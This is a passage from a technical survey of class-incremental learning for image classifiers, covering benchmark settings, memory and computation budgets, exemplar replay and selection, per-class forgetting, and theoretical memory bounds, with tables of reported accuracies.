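| Fixed number per class | Keeping more than 20 images of an old class | Storage that can grow slowly | Much the same |
| Exemplar-free | Keeping any old image | A duty to delete images | Good if the owner may keep the network |
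| Equal tasks | Starting with a large share of the classes | A classifier that starts small | Fair, since an owner can often wait and collect more |
| Half of the classes first | Nothing extra | A working classifier that needs additions | Good |
| One pass | Returning to a new image later | A stream too fast to store | Good for such streams, poor for images already on disk |
| Few-shot | Using more than a few images per new class | Rare animals or defects | Good for the new classes |
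| Pretrained start | Usually, keeping old images | A downloaded network | Good, but the network may already know similar classes |
| Fixed computation | Exceeding a set number of training steps per update | Limited time or money | Good for servers |

Exemplar-free learning is older than the iCaRL benchmark. Elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting store no images, and *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the strict setting of the field's early years. Researchers relaxed it when they noticed how much a few exemplars helped. Rebuffi and colleagues left to future work the case in which a learner can't keep raw images, "e.g. for privacy reasons".

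The size of the first task strongly affects the scores. Suppose a network correctly classifies 75% of the images from the first 50 classes and then stops learning. After five more tasks of ten classes each, its final accuracy is 37.5%, and its mean accuracy over the six stages is 53%. If the same 100 classes are split into ten equal tasks, a network that reaches 80% on the first task and then stops learning ends at 8% and averages 23%. Starting with half of the classes therefore rewards methods that change the network very little. The 2023 survey likewise notes that this split requires more stability.

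In the one-pass setting, usually called online learning, the learner sees each new image once. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses batches of ten images and gives robots and small devices with sensors as examples of where this setting applies. Most online methods are still allowed to store exemplars. A device with room for exemplars could often keep the new images for a second pass, if it has time for one. All 5,000 images of a CIFAR-100 task take up 15 MB.

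One pass also leaves a network poorly trained. With batches of ten, one pass over a task of 5,000 images allows 500 training steps, while the 170 passes in the 2023 survey, with batches of 128, allow more than 6,600. A low online score therefore reflects too little training as well as forgetting, so joint training limited to one pass is a fairer reference than ordinary joint training. The one-pass limit can also reverse the ranking of two methods. BiC, which rescales the scores of new classes, finished slightly ahead of iCaRL on CIFAR-100 in the survey, but in Li and colleagues' online test BiC reached 6.0% and iCaRL 16.2%.

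Many users start from a pretrained network, but doing so in a benchmark makes the results harder to interpret. The survey does not test a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K on the 1,000-class ImageNet, because the pretraining data already included those images. The overlap with CIFAR-100 is less obvious, but the 21,000 classes in ImageNet-21K probably cover most of the everyday objects and animals in CIFAR-100.

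The usual restriction is on storage, but *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) restricts computation instead. Its learner may store every image but can run only a fixed number of training steps per update. In one experiment it starts with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and receives 60,000 more at each of 20 updates. Each update consists of 400 steps with 1,500 images per step, or 600,000 images in total, which is equivalent to 48% of the stored images at the first update and 25% at the last.

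Under this rule the total computation grows in proportion to the number of updates, whereas with retraining on everything it grows with the square of that number. Prabhu and colleagues tested distillation, several ways of choosing images and several corrections of the output layer, and found that none beat the simplest method, which draws training images uniformly from everything stored so far. All the experiments started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the result may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

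### Saved networks and the 603 images

A limit on exemplars restricts the memory used for stored images but not the memory used for the network. DER trains a new feature extractor for each task, freezes the old ones and passes the features from all of them to one output layer. The old features therefore don't change, but after ten tasks the learner has to store ten feature extractors. Rebuffi and colleagues required a learner's resources to stay bounded, and had already noted that methods that keep growing the network violate this requirement.

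*A Model or 603 Exemplars* takes its title from a conversion between networks and images. A ResNet-32 has 463,504 weights of four bytes each, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 one-byte values, so a saved network takes as much space as

$$\frac{463{,}504 \times 4}{3{,}072} \approx 603 \text{ images}$$

The exemplar limit doesn't count the memory used to store additional networks. On CIFAR-100, DER's nine additional networks take as much space as more than 5,400 images, nearly three times the official limit of 2,000. For ImageNet, one ResNet-18 takes as much space as 297 uncompressed photographs.

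In their 2023 survey, Zhou and colleagues gave the other methods enough additional exemplars to use as much memory as DER, 23.5 MB in total. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Their own method, MEMO, shares the lower layers among all tasks and adds only new upper layers, so it has room for more exemplars than DER.

| Method | Accuracy with 2,000 exemplars | Exemplars at equal memory | Accuracy at equal memory |
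|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 41.0% | 7,431 | 55.6% |
| iCaRL | 49.5% | 7,431 | 58.5% |
| BiC | 50.8% | 7,431 | 59.6% |
| Weight aligning | 52.3% | 7,431 | 59.3% |
| DER | 58.6% | 2,000 | 60.3% |
| MEMO | 58.5% | 3,312 | 62.0% |

DER's lead over iCaRL shrinks from 9.1 points to 1.7. Even the smaller lead may be overstated, because DER's accuracy differs by 1.7 points between the two columns although its networks and exemplars are the same in both. If both comparisons had used DER's lower accuracy, the smaller lead would have disappeared.

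When Zhou and colleagues reduced the total memory, DER and MEMO, which save networks, had to use smaller ones and did worse than methods that used the space for exemplars. With plenty of memory, keeping additional networks was more accurate. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) also calls comparisons between methods with very different memory needs unfair, and puts the total memory for DyTox, a transformer with a learned vector per task, at 1,833 MB on ImageNet. It argues that a larger store of exemplars can't make up for the advantages of a growing network, although on CIFAR-100 it nearly does.

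Methods that use the same amount of memory can still differ in how much computation they need and where the memory has to be. With 5,000 new images, a pass through the training data takes about 1.8 times as much computation with 7,431 exemplars as with 2,000. DER has to run all ten feature extractors on every test image. Its networks also have to be on the device that classifies images, whereas exemplars can stay on the training server.

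Even if no method saves a network, the number of stored images can be a misleading measure of memory use, because images can be compressed. In *Memory Efficient Class-Incremental Learning for Image Classification*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) store more exemplars in the same space by lowering their quality. If a compressed image takes a quarter of the space, a store for 2,000 originals holds 8,000 compressed images. However, compressed images have different features from the originals, so a network trained on them can do badly on ordinary photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by training on both the original and compressed versions of each new image.

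### One budget in megabytes

Li and colleagues extend this accounting to everything a method stores. Their software library, LibContinual, reimplements 19 methods and measures, in megabytes, the storage taken by their images, features, saved networks, added weights and learned prompts (small sets of numbers fed to a frozen transformer along with the image). The total for iCaRL on CIFAR-100 is 9.93 MB. The 2,000 images take 6.14 MB, and the working network and a copy saved for distillation take 1.89 MB each.

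A limit on exemplars does not count the other memory a method uses. GPM keeps no images, but it stores large matrices, which it uses to remove the parts of each weight update that would interfere with old tasks. These matrices take up 23 MB, as much as 7,600 CIFAR images.

The memory budget changes some rankings. Weight aligning beats iCaRL on CIFAR-100 when both have 2,000 exemplars, but on CIFAR-10, with about 100 MB each, iCaRL reaches 91.4% and weight aligning 82.3%. The different dataset may account for part of this reversal. A 100 MB budget also nearly removes the restriction on old data, because the space left after storing iCaRL's two networks can hold more than 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

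Methods with a pretrained transformer do best by far, and they appear to need little memory. RanPAC, which sends the transformer's features through a fixed random layer, reaches 90.6% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. CODA-Prompt, which learns prompts, reaches 83.8% with 15.7 MB. On TinyImageNet, increasing RanPAC's memory from 16 to 439 MB raises its accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%.

These totals are small because Li and colleagues count only the memory a method needs beyond its basic network, so that they can compare what the methods add. The ViT-B/16 transformer has about 86 million weights, which take up 343 MB, more than twice as much as the whole CIFAR-100 training set. Someone who already has the transformer on a server can reasonably ignore its size. On a small device, it would matter more than anything the budget counts, and the same space would hold a ResNet-32 and every CIFAR-100 image.

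The library also applies its definition inconsistently. Its 9.93 MB figure for iCaRL includes the working network, but a worked example gives 0.49 MB for L2P, an earlier method that learns prompts, which is far too little to include the transformer. L2P then appears at over 440 MB in the accuracy comparison, where it is criticised as wasteful. L2P's place in the memory ranking is therefore unreliable, and so is the claim that CODA-Prompt needs less than 4% as much memory.

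### What researchers limit and what they measure

Limits on stored images became far more common than limits on computation, even though storage on a server usually costs far less than training. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues examined papers from four conferences held in 2022 and 2023 (ECCV, NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML). They searched for titles with words such as "continual", "incremental" or "forgetting" and removed irrelevant papers, which left 77. All but three limited the number of stored samples, and most stored no raw samples.

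Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, more than half of which didn't mention how much computation their methods needed. Others discussed it without numbers or compared it between methods, often in an appendix. Verwimp and colleagues name only three papers that set a fixed limit on computation and two that tried to minimise it. Three papers had no storage limit. One was the study by Prabhu and colleagues, and the other two dealt with reinforcement learning and document retrieval.

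The count covers continual learning in general, so the proportions for image classification alone may differ, and the papers it describes are now three or four years old. Cho and colleagues later compared a selection of papers by whether they tested small, large or unlimited memory and whether they limited computation. They found that several recent papers had tried to reduce computation but had not varied the amount of memory. Because they compared only a selection, their findings can't establish how common each practice is today.

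### Classes that never return

In the standard benchmark, each class appears in only one task. Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) object in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* that real data streams naturally repeat earlier classes. For instance, a wildlife camera keeps photographing foxes after its classifier has started training on otters.

One benchmark allows control over how often classes repeat across tasks. It divides the images into $N$ tasks with $K$ slots each, and every slot holds images of a single class. With CIFAR-100 and ten tasks, ten slots per task give the standard benchmark, because each class fills exactly one slot. With 20 slots per task, each class fills two slots with 250 images each and usually appears in two tasks. With 100 slots per task, every class appears in every task. The learner still sees each image in only one task, even when its class returns.

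Replay's advantage over the other methods shrank as repetition increased, although the others needed a lot of repetition to catch up. On TinyImageNet, Learning without Forgetting eventually did better than replay. A second generator, which can also repeat individual images, produced much longer sequences of 500 tasks. On these, even plain fine-tuning gradually accumulated knowledge of classes that were absent from many tasks. A method's rank on the standard benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of how useful it is when classes return often.

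Repetition also creates a difficulty, because some classes return often and others hardly ever. Hemati and colleagues give rare classes a larger share of the exemplars, since the stream refreshes the common ones. This improved accuracy on rare classes without reducing it on common ones. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024), which describes a research competition on this problem, controls repetition with a probability instead of slots. Each class appears in only one task when the probability is zero, and returns in every later task when it is one.

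The standard benchmark still has defenders, and even Hemati and colleagues grant that it is easy to use and has helped drive research. It is also a useful worst case, because a learner can't control whether old classes return. Even when foxes return to the wildlife camera, the new photographs arrive without labels, so someone has to label them before they can be used as ordinary training images.

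### Task boundaries and the choice of classes

Prabhu and colleagues criticise the assumption that the boundaries between tasks are given during training. On a photo-sharing site, the mix of images changes gradually, with no clear point where one task ends and the next begins. Many methods, including learning without forgetting and elastic weight consolidation, need such a point because that is when they copy the network or calculate the importance of its weights.

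The objection is much weaker for a classifier that an organisation updates deliberately. Somebody has to decide to add a class such as otters, collect photographs and label them, and the start of training provides a natural boundary. The objection applies mainly to systems that learn continuously from a stream of data.

Li and colleagues object that benchmarks usually group related classes into a task, which gives a learner helpful context that it may not have in practice. To test this, they took five datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of objects, and compared making each dataset a task with shuffling the classes of all five before forming the tasks. With shuffled classes, RanPAC's final accuracy fell from 87.1% to 58.0%, iCaRL's stayed at about 81%, and the accuracy of a method with several specialised modules rose from 52.9% to 76.8%.

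Such large changes are a good reason to test more than one order. The objection hardly applies to the usual CIFAR-100 benchmark, which already puts the classes in random order. Its weakness is that many papers use the same random order, generated with seed 1993, so researchers could gradually adapt their methods to that order. Rebuffi and colleagues used ten different orders.

### Tuning on tasks that have not arrived

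Most methods have settings that someone must choose in advance, such as the strength of a penalty. If a researcher trains on the whole sequence of tasks with several values and keeps the best, the choice depends on the later tasks. Someone running a classifier in practice can't do this, because the later classes don't exist yet.

The best strength $\lambda$ for the penalty in elastic weight consolidation differed by a factor of 10,000 between two studies. For their 2023 survey, Zhou and colleagues tried five values between 1 and 10,000 and found that 1,000 worked best. Hemati and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 and found that 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-100, while large values reduced accuracy to about that of fine-tuning. The experiments used different networks, and probably different versions of the penalty, so the best values needn't agree. But a model's owner who has only the first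 task's data would have little basis for choosing between them.

Tuning every method in the same way can still give a fair ranking if all the methods are equally sensitive to their settings, but it doesn't make the resulting accuracies achievable in practice. Masana and colleagues avoided the problem in their survey by choosing settings one task at a time.

Using test images to choose a network is a more serious fault. Rebuffi and colleagues considered repeated testing harmless because the algorithm never learns the results, but the people developing it do. *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined the training procedures of eight few-shot methods and found that five exposed the test set during training. Many methods in this field use the test set to decide which pass of the first session produced the best network. Some use the test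 images of the final session, which include classes the network has not yet been trained on.

The eight methods also trained on the first classes for 100 to 600 passes, and some used stronger random changes to the images. Kim, Hwang and colleagues propose setting aside a tenth of the first session's training images to choose the network, and comparing methods at equal training times.

### Joint training when new classes have few images

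The few-shot setting also undermines the usual reference. In the standard version for CIFAR-100, the learner starts with 60 classes and all 500 training images of each. It then receives the other 40 classes five at a time, with five images per class. The new classes therefore make up 40% of the test set but supply 200 of the 30,200 training images, or 0.7%.

Joint training on all these images eliminates forgetting but not the imbalance. An old class has a hundred times as many images as a new one, so the network learns to favour the old classes, the reverse of the usual recency bias. Kim, Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary joint training reached 48.1% accuracy after the last session, almost the same as the 48.0% a network would score if it classified 80% of the old classes' images correctly and none of the new ones'.

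They then added three techniques from research on unbalanced datasets. One of them, CMO, creates more varied images of the rare classes by blending them with images of common ones. Another, Balanced Softmax, changes the probabilities used in training to

$$p_k = \frac{n_k\, e^{o_k}}{\sum_j n_j\, e^{o_j}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training images of class $k$. Multiplying by 500 instead of 5 has the same effect as adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to an old class's logit. The network no longer has to learn this advantage from the data, and it disappears when the ordinary logits decide the class of a test image. The remaining technique, ImbSAM, adjusts the training steps to make the network generalise better on rare classes.

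| Joint training on CIFAR-100, few-shot setting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1% |
| With CMO | 50.1% |
| With CMO and Balanced Softmax | 55.5% |
| With all three | 55.8% |

In few-shot benchmarks, ordinary joint training understates what training on all the data can achieve, because some classes have far fewer images than others. Correcting for this imbalance raises the joint-training result by nearly eight points with the same images. Recent few-shot methods had beaten only the uncorrected result, which isn't good evidence that learning in stages does no harm or even helps. The usual CIFAR-100 benchmark gives every class 500 images, so its joint-training figures don't have this problem. A wildlife camera's collection might, for example if it has 500 photographs of foxes and only five of otters.

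## How much is recovered by storing some old images

Replay trains on the new images and a small stored sample of the old ones, so its loss estimates the joint loss, the loss over all old and new images.

### Replay as an estimate of joint training

Let $P$ be the set of exemplars. At task $t$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{joint}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^i}\ell(x,y;\theta) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D^t}\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

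$$L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = w\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(x,y;\theta) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D^t}\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

If each old class had 500 images and 20 random ones remain, setting $w$ to 25 makes the first sum correct on average for any fixed network weights. Plain replay sets $w$ to 1, which gives the old classes too little influence and contributes to the recency bias. Tamajo and colleagues describe a common compromise that gives the exemplars and the new images equal total weight. At the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, this gives old images half the total weight, compared with 29% in plain replay with 2,000 exemplars and 90% in joint training.

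The right weight doesn't remove the error from using a small sample. For an old class $c$ with exemplars $P_c$ and original images $D_c$, Tamajo and colleagues define this error as the difference between two gradients:

$$b_c(\theta) = \nabla \bar{L}(\theta; P_c) - \nabla \bar{L}(\theta; D_c)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss. Suppose one component of the gradient varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 20 random images out of 500 then typically misses the class average by 0.22. With 80 images the error is 0.10, and with 200 it is 0.05. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many images at first.

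These figures apply only to weights chosen independently of the exemplars, but replay trains the network on them. With 170 passes per task, as in the 2023 survey by Zhou and colleagues, an exemplar from the first task may be used as many as 1,530 more times over the next nine tasks. The network may then assign the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every stored fox photograph but only 0.60 on the discarded ones. In that case, the gradient on the fox logit has a magnitude of 0.01 on the stored photographs, compared with 0.40 on the discarded ones, which joint training would include, so replay barely corrects the network even though its predictions for many foxes still need correcting.

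Tamajo and colleagues review earlier studies that found signs of overfitting to the stored images. In one, replay kept the network in a region of low loss on the stored images, but those images represented the old data only coarsely. In another, the features and gradients computed from the stored images collapsed into a few dominant directions.

### Choosing the exemplars

Since so few images remain, it seems worth choosing them well. The best-known procedure is herding, which iCaRL uses. It selects images whose average features stay close to the average for the whole class:

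1. Compute the features of all training images of the class, and their mean $\mu$.
2. Keep the image whose features are closest to $\mu$.
3. Add the image that brings the mean of the kept images closest to $\mu$, and repeat until the store is full.

In step $k$, with $p_1, \dots, p_{k-1}$ already chosen, the next exemplar is

$$p_k = \arg\min_{x}\left\lVert \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big(\phi(x) + \sum_{j<k}\phi(p_j)\Big)\right\rVert$$

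Suppose six fox photographs have a single feature with the values 0, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10, so the mean is 5. Herding first takes the 5 and then the 6, which gives a mean of 5.5. Its third choice is the 2, because this brings the mean to 4.33, while the 7 would bring it to 6. The three photographs nearest the mean are the 5, 6 and 7, none of which is below it. When new classes need space, the learner discards the images it chose last, so those that remain are still a good selection for their number.

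Masana and colleagues compared herding with random choice and four other selection rules, using 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Two of the four rules keep the images that are hardest for the network to classify, either because its predicted probabilities are spread over many classes or because the correct class has a low score. The other two keep the easiest images by the same measures.

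| Exemplars kept | Plain replay | EEIL | BiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 40.8% | 39.9% |
| Herding | 36.5% | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Most spread-out probabilities | 21.8% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| Least spread-out probabilities | 29.0% | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| Lowest score for the correct class | 20.4% | 27.4% | 25.3% |
| Highest score for the correct class | 27.1% | 31.3% | 35.8% |

Herding raises accuracy by 3.0 points for BiC and 1.3 for EEIL, and lowers it by 0.6 for plain replay. Elsewhere, the survey reports 37.9% for plain replay with herding in what appears to be the same experiment, so differences of about a point mean little. A poor choice of images lowers accuracy by much more than a good choice raises it. Storing only difficult images of foxes misrepresents the class, as does storing only easy ones, whereas a random sample contains both.

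Changing the sampling rule also had little effect in a later experiment. Cho and colleagues tried reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far an equal chance of being in the store. It improved plain replay by 0.7 points with 20 exemplars per class and by less than 0.1 points with 200. The small effect is unsurprising because reservoir sampling is itself a form of random choice.

### Accuracy as the store grows

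In the running example, fine-tuning ends at 7.9% accuracy and joint training at 66.3%. Adding 2,000 exemplars raises fine-tuning to 37.9%, so storing 4% of the training images recovers about half of the gap.

The same experiment with 20 exemplars per class ends at 34.6%. By the last task the two stores are almost the same size, at 2,000 and 1,800 old images, but the larger one held far more images per class earlier on. After two tasks, when it held 200 images of each old class, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 49.9% with 20 per class. Part of that early advantage apparently remains in the weights, even after the learner has discarded most of the extra images.

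Masana and colleagues also varied the number of exemplars per class. For BiC, going from 10 to 20 adds 6.2 points and going from 20 to 40 adds 4.8, so the gain from each additional image per class falls from 0.62 to 0.24 points. With 160 of the 500 images per class, BiC, EEIL and IL2M come quite close to joint training. These 16,000 images take up 49 MB. iCaRL and LUCIR start higher but gain less from each addition, which Masana and colleagues attribute to how these methods classify images.

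With fewer than about five stored images per class, EEIL, BiC and IL2M do worse than fine-tuning with no old images and the old classes' output weights frozen. The few old images vary too little to counteract the large gradients from the new classes. A very small store can therefore be worse than none unless the method also protects the output layer.

Exemplars don't always combine well with other protection against forgetting. With 2,000 exemplars, elastic weight consolidation reaches 28.1%, about ten points below plain replay. It did better in the survey's ImageNet test, which split 1,000 classes into 25 tasks and kept 20 exemplars per class. There, elastic weight consolidation and plain replay both beat LUCIR and IL2M. BiC did best but ended at only 32.4%, so 20 exemplars per class are far from enough on a large dataset.

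### When there is plenty of memory

Cho and colleagues extended the curve to the point where every old training image is stored. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, keeping between 20 and all 500 training images of each old class, and averaged the results over five runs. The methods they compared include DER and MEMO, which add network parts for each task, and FOSTER, which doubles the network's size.

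Cho and colleagues' figures are higher than those in the running example, apparently because they are averages over the ten stages. With no exemplars, replay is just fine-tuning, for which they report 26.1%. This is close to the 26.25% that Zhou and colleagues measured for fine-tuning as an average over stages; their figure after the last stage was 9.09%.

| Images per old class | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 500 |
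|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| BiC | 53.7% | 61.1% | 65.6% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Weight aligning | 61.3% | 63.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| DER | 64.0% | 67.3% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| MEMO | 62.0% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 73.7% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| FOSTER | 66.2% | 65.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Weight space consolidation | 52.2% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 74.5% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

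For plain replay, the first 20 images per class add 22.6 points and the last 300 add only 5.4. The methods differ by almost 18 points with 20 images per class and by about 5 with all 500. Plain replay overtakes BiC at 100 images and matches weight aligning at 200 and DER and MEMO at 400, but it scores below FOSTER at every size. Bias correction has less to correct as the classes become balanced, and the distillation that BiC and weight aligning also use may then limit the network's performance.

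With 200 images stored per class, the three methods that enlarge the network are still 2 to 3 points ahead of plain replay, so the claim in the study's abstract that simple replay outperforms the best methods once memory is sufficient is too strong for the middle of this range. Their disadvantage is training time, since FOSTER takes four to five times as long to train as plain replay. The pattern was similar on a larger subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, where plain replay's accuracy rose from 50.5% with 20 images per class to 81.1% with 600, slightly above DER's 80.5%.

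A larger store also increases the computation needed for replay. With $m$ images stored per old class, one pass over the training data in each of the ten sessions uses $50{,}000 + 450m$ images in total.

| Images per old class | Images processed, compared with fine-tuning | Share of the cost of using all old images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 times | 21% |
| 80 | 1.7 times | 31% |
| 200 | 2.8 times | 51% |
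| 500 | 5.5 times | 100% |

With 200 images per class, replay achieves about nine tenths of the total improvement over fine-tuning, using half the computation needed when all old images are stored. With 80 images per class, it achieves about three quarters of the improvement using a third of the computation. This saving is useful, but much smaller than the saving in storage.

### Difficulty learning new classes

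As more old images were stored, accuracy on the newest task fell for most methods. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a loss of plasticity. In their account, the mixture of old and new images comes to resemble the previous session's training data, so the network changes little and keeps reusing its old features.

Training loss is better evidence than new-class accuracy that a network is learning less well, because new-class accuracy also depends on how many old images are stored. When few are stored, a network assigns too many images to the newest classes, which inflates its accuracy on them. A larger store reduces that bias, so new-class accuracy would fall even if the network learned just as well. With every old image available, a network that restarted from fresh weights before each task reached a lower training loss than one that continued from its old weights, which is a form of the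 warm-start problem.

The proposed remedy, weight space consolidation, adds two steps to plain replay. After the first few passes over a new task, it ranks the weights by how strong and consistent their gradients have been. It leaves the top 20% unchanged and moves each of the others halfway back to its value at the end of the previous task. For the remaining passes, it keeps a running average of the weights, which becomes the final network. Neither step needs extra stored images or gradients, so training takes about as long as plain replay.

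The method improves on plain replay by 3.5 points with 20 images per class, 2.9 with 200 and 1.1 with 500. Much of this gain depends on using both steps together. When the study tested the steps separately with 200 images per class, plain replay reached 71.6%, the partial reset alone 70.8%, averaging alone 72.3% and both steps together 73.6%. The reset therefore doesn't restore the lost ability by itself, but it makes the averaging more effective.

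Another comparison, by Cho and colleagues, shows when the old network is worth keeping. At each stage, they trained one network from scratch on the new and stored images, and continued training the others from their existing weights.

| Images per old class | 20 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 46.2% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 66.1% | 71.6% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
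| Weight space consolidation | 52.2% | 67.3% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

With up to 200 stored images per class, starting from the old weights improves accuracy, probably because they preserve something from the discarded images. With 300 or more, training from scratch is at least as accurate, so someone who has kept most of the old images and has enough compute to retrain gains no accuracy by starting from the old weights.

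### Replay on a fixed computation budget

In the fixed-budget experiments of Prabhu and colleagues, the learner stores all the data but gets only 400 training steps each time new classes arrive. Under this limit, joint training is the same as replay from a store that always has unseen images left.

Methods that need more computation per step get fewer steps. Distillation runs each image through a second network, so it gets 267 steps. Selecting images by clustering or by their loss takes even more computation, so it gets 200. Besides adding new classes to ImageNet, Prabhu and colleagues tested the same images in random order and a collection of landmark photographs in order of upload, with 100 steps per update.

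| Test | Plain replay | With a strong form of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New classes added to ImageNet | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Same images in random order | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Landmarks by upload date | 35.7% | 26.4% |

These figures are averages over 20 updates. Distillation falls furthest behind when training is shortest. On the landmarks, its final deficit was 11.4 points with a budget of 40 steps and 3.9 points with 400, so much of the deficit at 40 steps comes from the short training. The ranking stayed the same when the landmarks arrived in 50 or 200 smaller updates.

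The choice of images again mattered little as long as some were old. Sampling equally from every class beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points when the images came in random order, and Prabhu and colleagues used it as their simple baseline in the later comparisons. Training only on the newest images made the network forget ImageNet entirely. Of the methods that correct the output layer, BiC was competitive but weight aligning failed.

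Training only the output layer takes about a third as much computation per step as training the whole network, so Prabhu and colleagues allowed three times as many steps for it. On the landmarks, it finished 23.7 points below training the whole network. When they started from a network that had also learned from a billion Instagram images, the gap was 9.5 points. Better features therefore closed more than half of the gap, but training the whole network still did better with the same computation.

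In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, training time grows with the number of stored images, so the experiment doesn't test the most practical option when storage is cheap, which is to keep all 45,000 old CIFAR-100 images and draw a new sample of 2,000 for each pass. This takes no more training than replaying the same 2,000 every time, and it avoids most of the overfitting.

### Some classes lose far more than others

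An average over all old classes can hide large differences. Tamajo and colleagues measured these in 1,200 training sessions on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes. They varied the order of the classes and the number in each task, and kept 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class's images. For each old class they calculated the share of its original accuracy that it had lost:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy when first learned} - \text{accuracy now}}{\text{accuracy when first learned}}$$

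The gap between the most and least forgotten classes averaged about 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet. If foxes were the least forgotten class and badgers the most, and both started at 80% accuracy, foxes might still be at 72% while badgers had dropped to 24%. The most forgotten half of the classes lost 0.25 to 0.28 more than the other half, so the imbalance isn't limited to a few outliers.

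The extreme gap widened between the second and third tasks, and Tamajo and colleagues conclude that the imbalance grows with each task. But the widening may partly reflect the number of old classes, which is twice as large in the third task, because the gap between the best and worst members of a group tends to increase with the group's size. The gap between the two halves, which is less sensitive to group size, hardly changed.

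The error $b_c$, measured in the output layer throughout training, was the best predictor of how much the network would forget each class. Its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet. The direct push from new classes on the old class's output weights was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.53 or less on Tiny ImageNet.

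Calculating $b_c$ requires the gradient from all the old images, so an owner can't do it after discarding them. A more practical response is to set aside a few old images for testing and give more exemplars to the classes the model classifies poorly. Tamajo and colleagues didn't test this, and it would leave fewer exemplars for the other classes.

### Why perfect retention needs perfect memory

All these results come from particular datasets and methods. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what any method would need to forget nothing.

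They start with a criterion for each task, for example that the average loss is below some limit. Let $S_i$ be the set of all weight settings that meet the criterion on task $i$. After task $t$, an optimal learner must have weights in

$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

and it must manage this for every possible sequence of tasks from the permitted collection.

A case with three weight settings, A, B and C, shows why this takes so much memory. Suppose A and B both work for the first task, and the learner stores only A. If B and C work for the second task, only B works for both. But the learner has no record of whether B or C worked for the first task. Because the next task is unknown, the learner must keep a record of every setting that still works, apart from differences that no future task could reveal. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. It requires storing everything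 about the old images that might later matter, though not necessarily the images themselves.

Finding a setting that belongs to all the sets is also computationally hard. An optimal learner could be used to decide whether a collection of sets has any element in common. For sufficiently complicated sets, that problem is NP-complete, so optimal continual learning is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. However, a learner that had kept every image would face the same search, so this hardness doesn't explain why losing the images does harm.

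Knoblauch and colleagues argue that their theorem explains why replay usually works better than penalties on the weights, since stored images come closer to perfect memory. That is plausible, but the theorem only describes learners that always meet the criterion. It can't be used to rank imperfect learners or predict how much accuracy storing 20 images per class will recover.

### A lower bound on memory

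Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, allow a small error and calculate how much memory is necessary. Their learner sees $k$ tasks in turn and must end with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on each. It can draw as many examples as it likes from a task while that task lasts. They prove that there are problems for which it needs on the order of

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\epsilon} \text{ bits}$$

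Here $b$ is the number of bits in one example, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the permitted classification rules are. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Learning one task takes roughly $d/\epsilon$ examples, so $db/\epsilon$ is about the size of one adequate training set. In the worst case, the learner therefore needs enough memory to store such a set for every task.

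The proof represents the learner's memory as messages between three people. In its simplest component, Alice holds a secret number between 1 and $B$, and Bob holds half of the other numbers. Charlie receives either Alice's number or one of Bob's and has to say whose it is. Alice can send a message to Bob, who can then send one to Charlie. If Alice reveals almost nothing about her number, Bob has to describe his whole set, which takes about $B$ bits.

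Suppose Alice has $kd$ independent secrets and doesn't know which one will matter. If her message is much shorter than $kd$ bits, it contains almost no information about that secret, and Bob must send about $B$ bits. Setting $B = kd$ makes Bob's message about $kd$ bits long. Alice's secrets represent the earlier tasks, Bob's numbers the last task, and Charlie's question a test image. The messages represent what the learner keeps in memory from one stage to the next, so at some point its memory must hold about $kd$ bits. A more elaborate version replaces the numbers with lines in a grid, which makes each secret require about $b$ bits.

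Without Charlie, Bob could keep Alice's rule for the old tasks and look up the answers to the last task in his own data. Because Charlie answers the question instead, the finished classifier must also fit into the memory.

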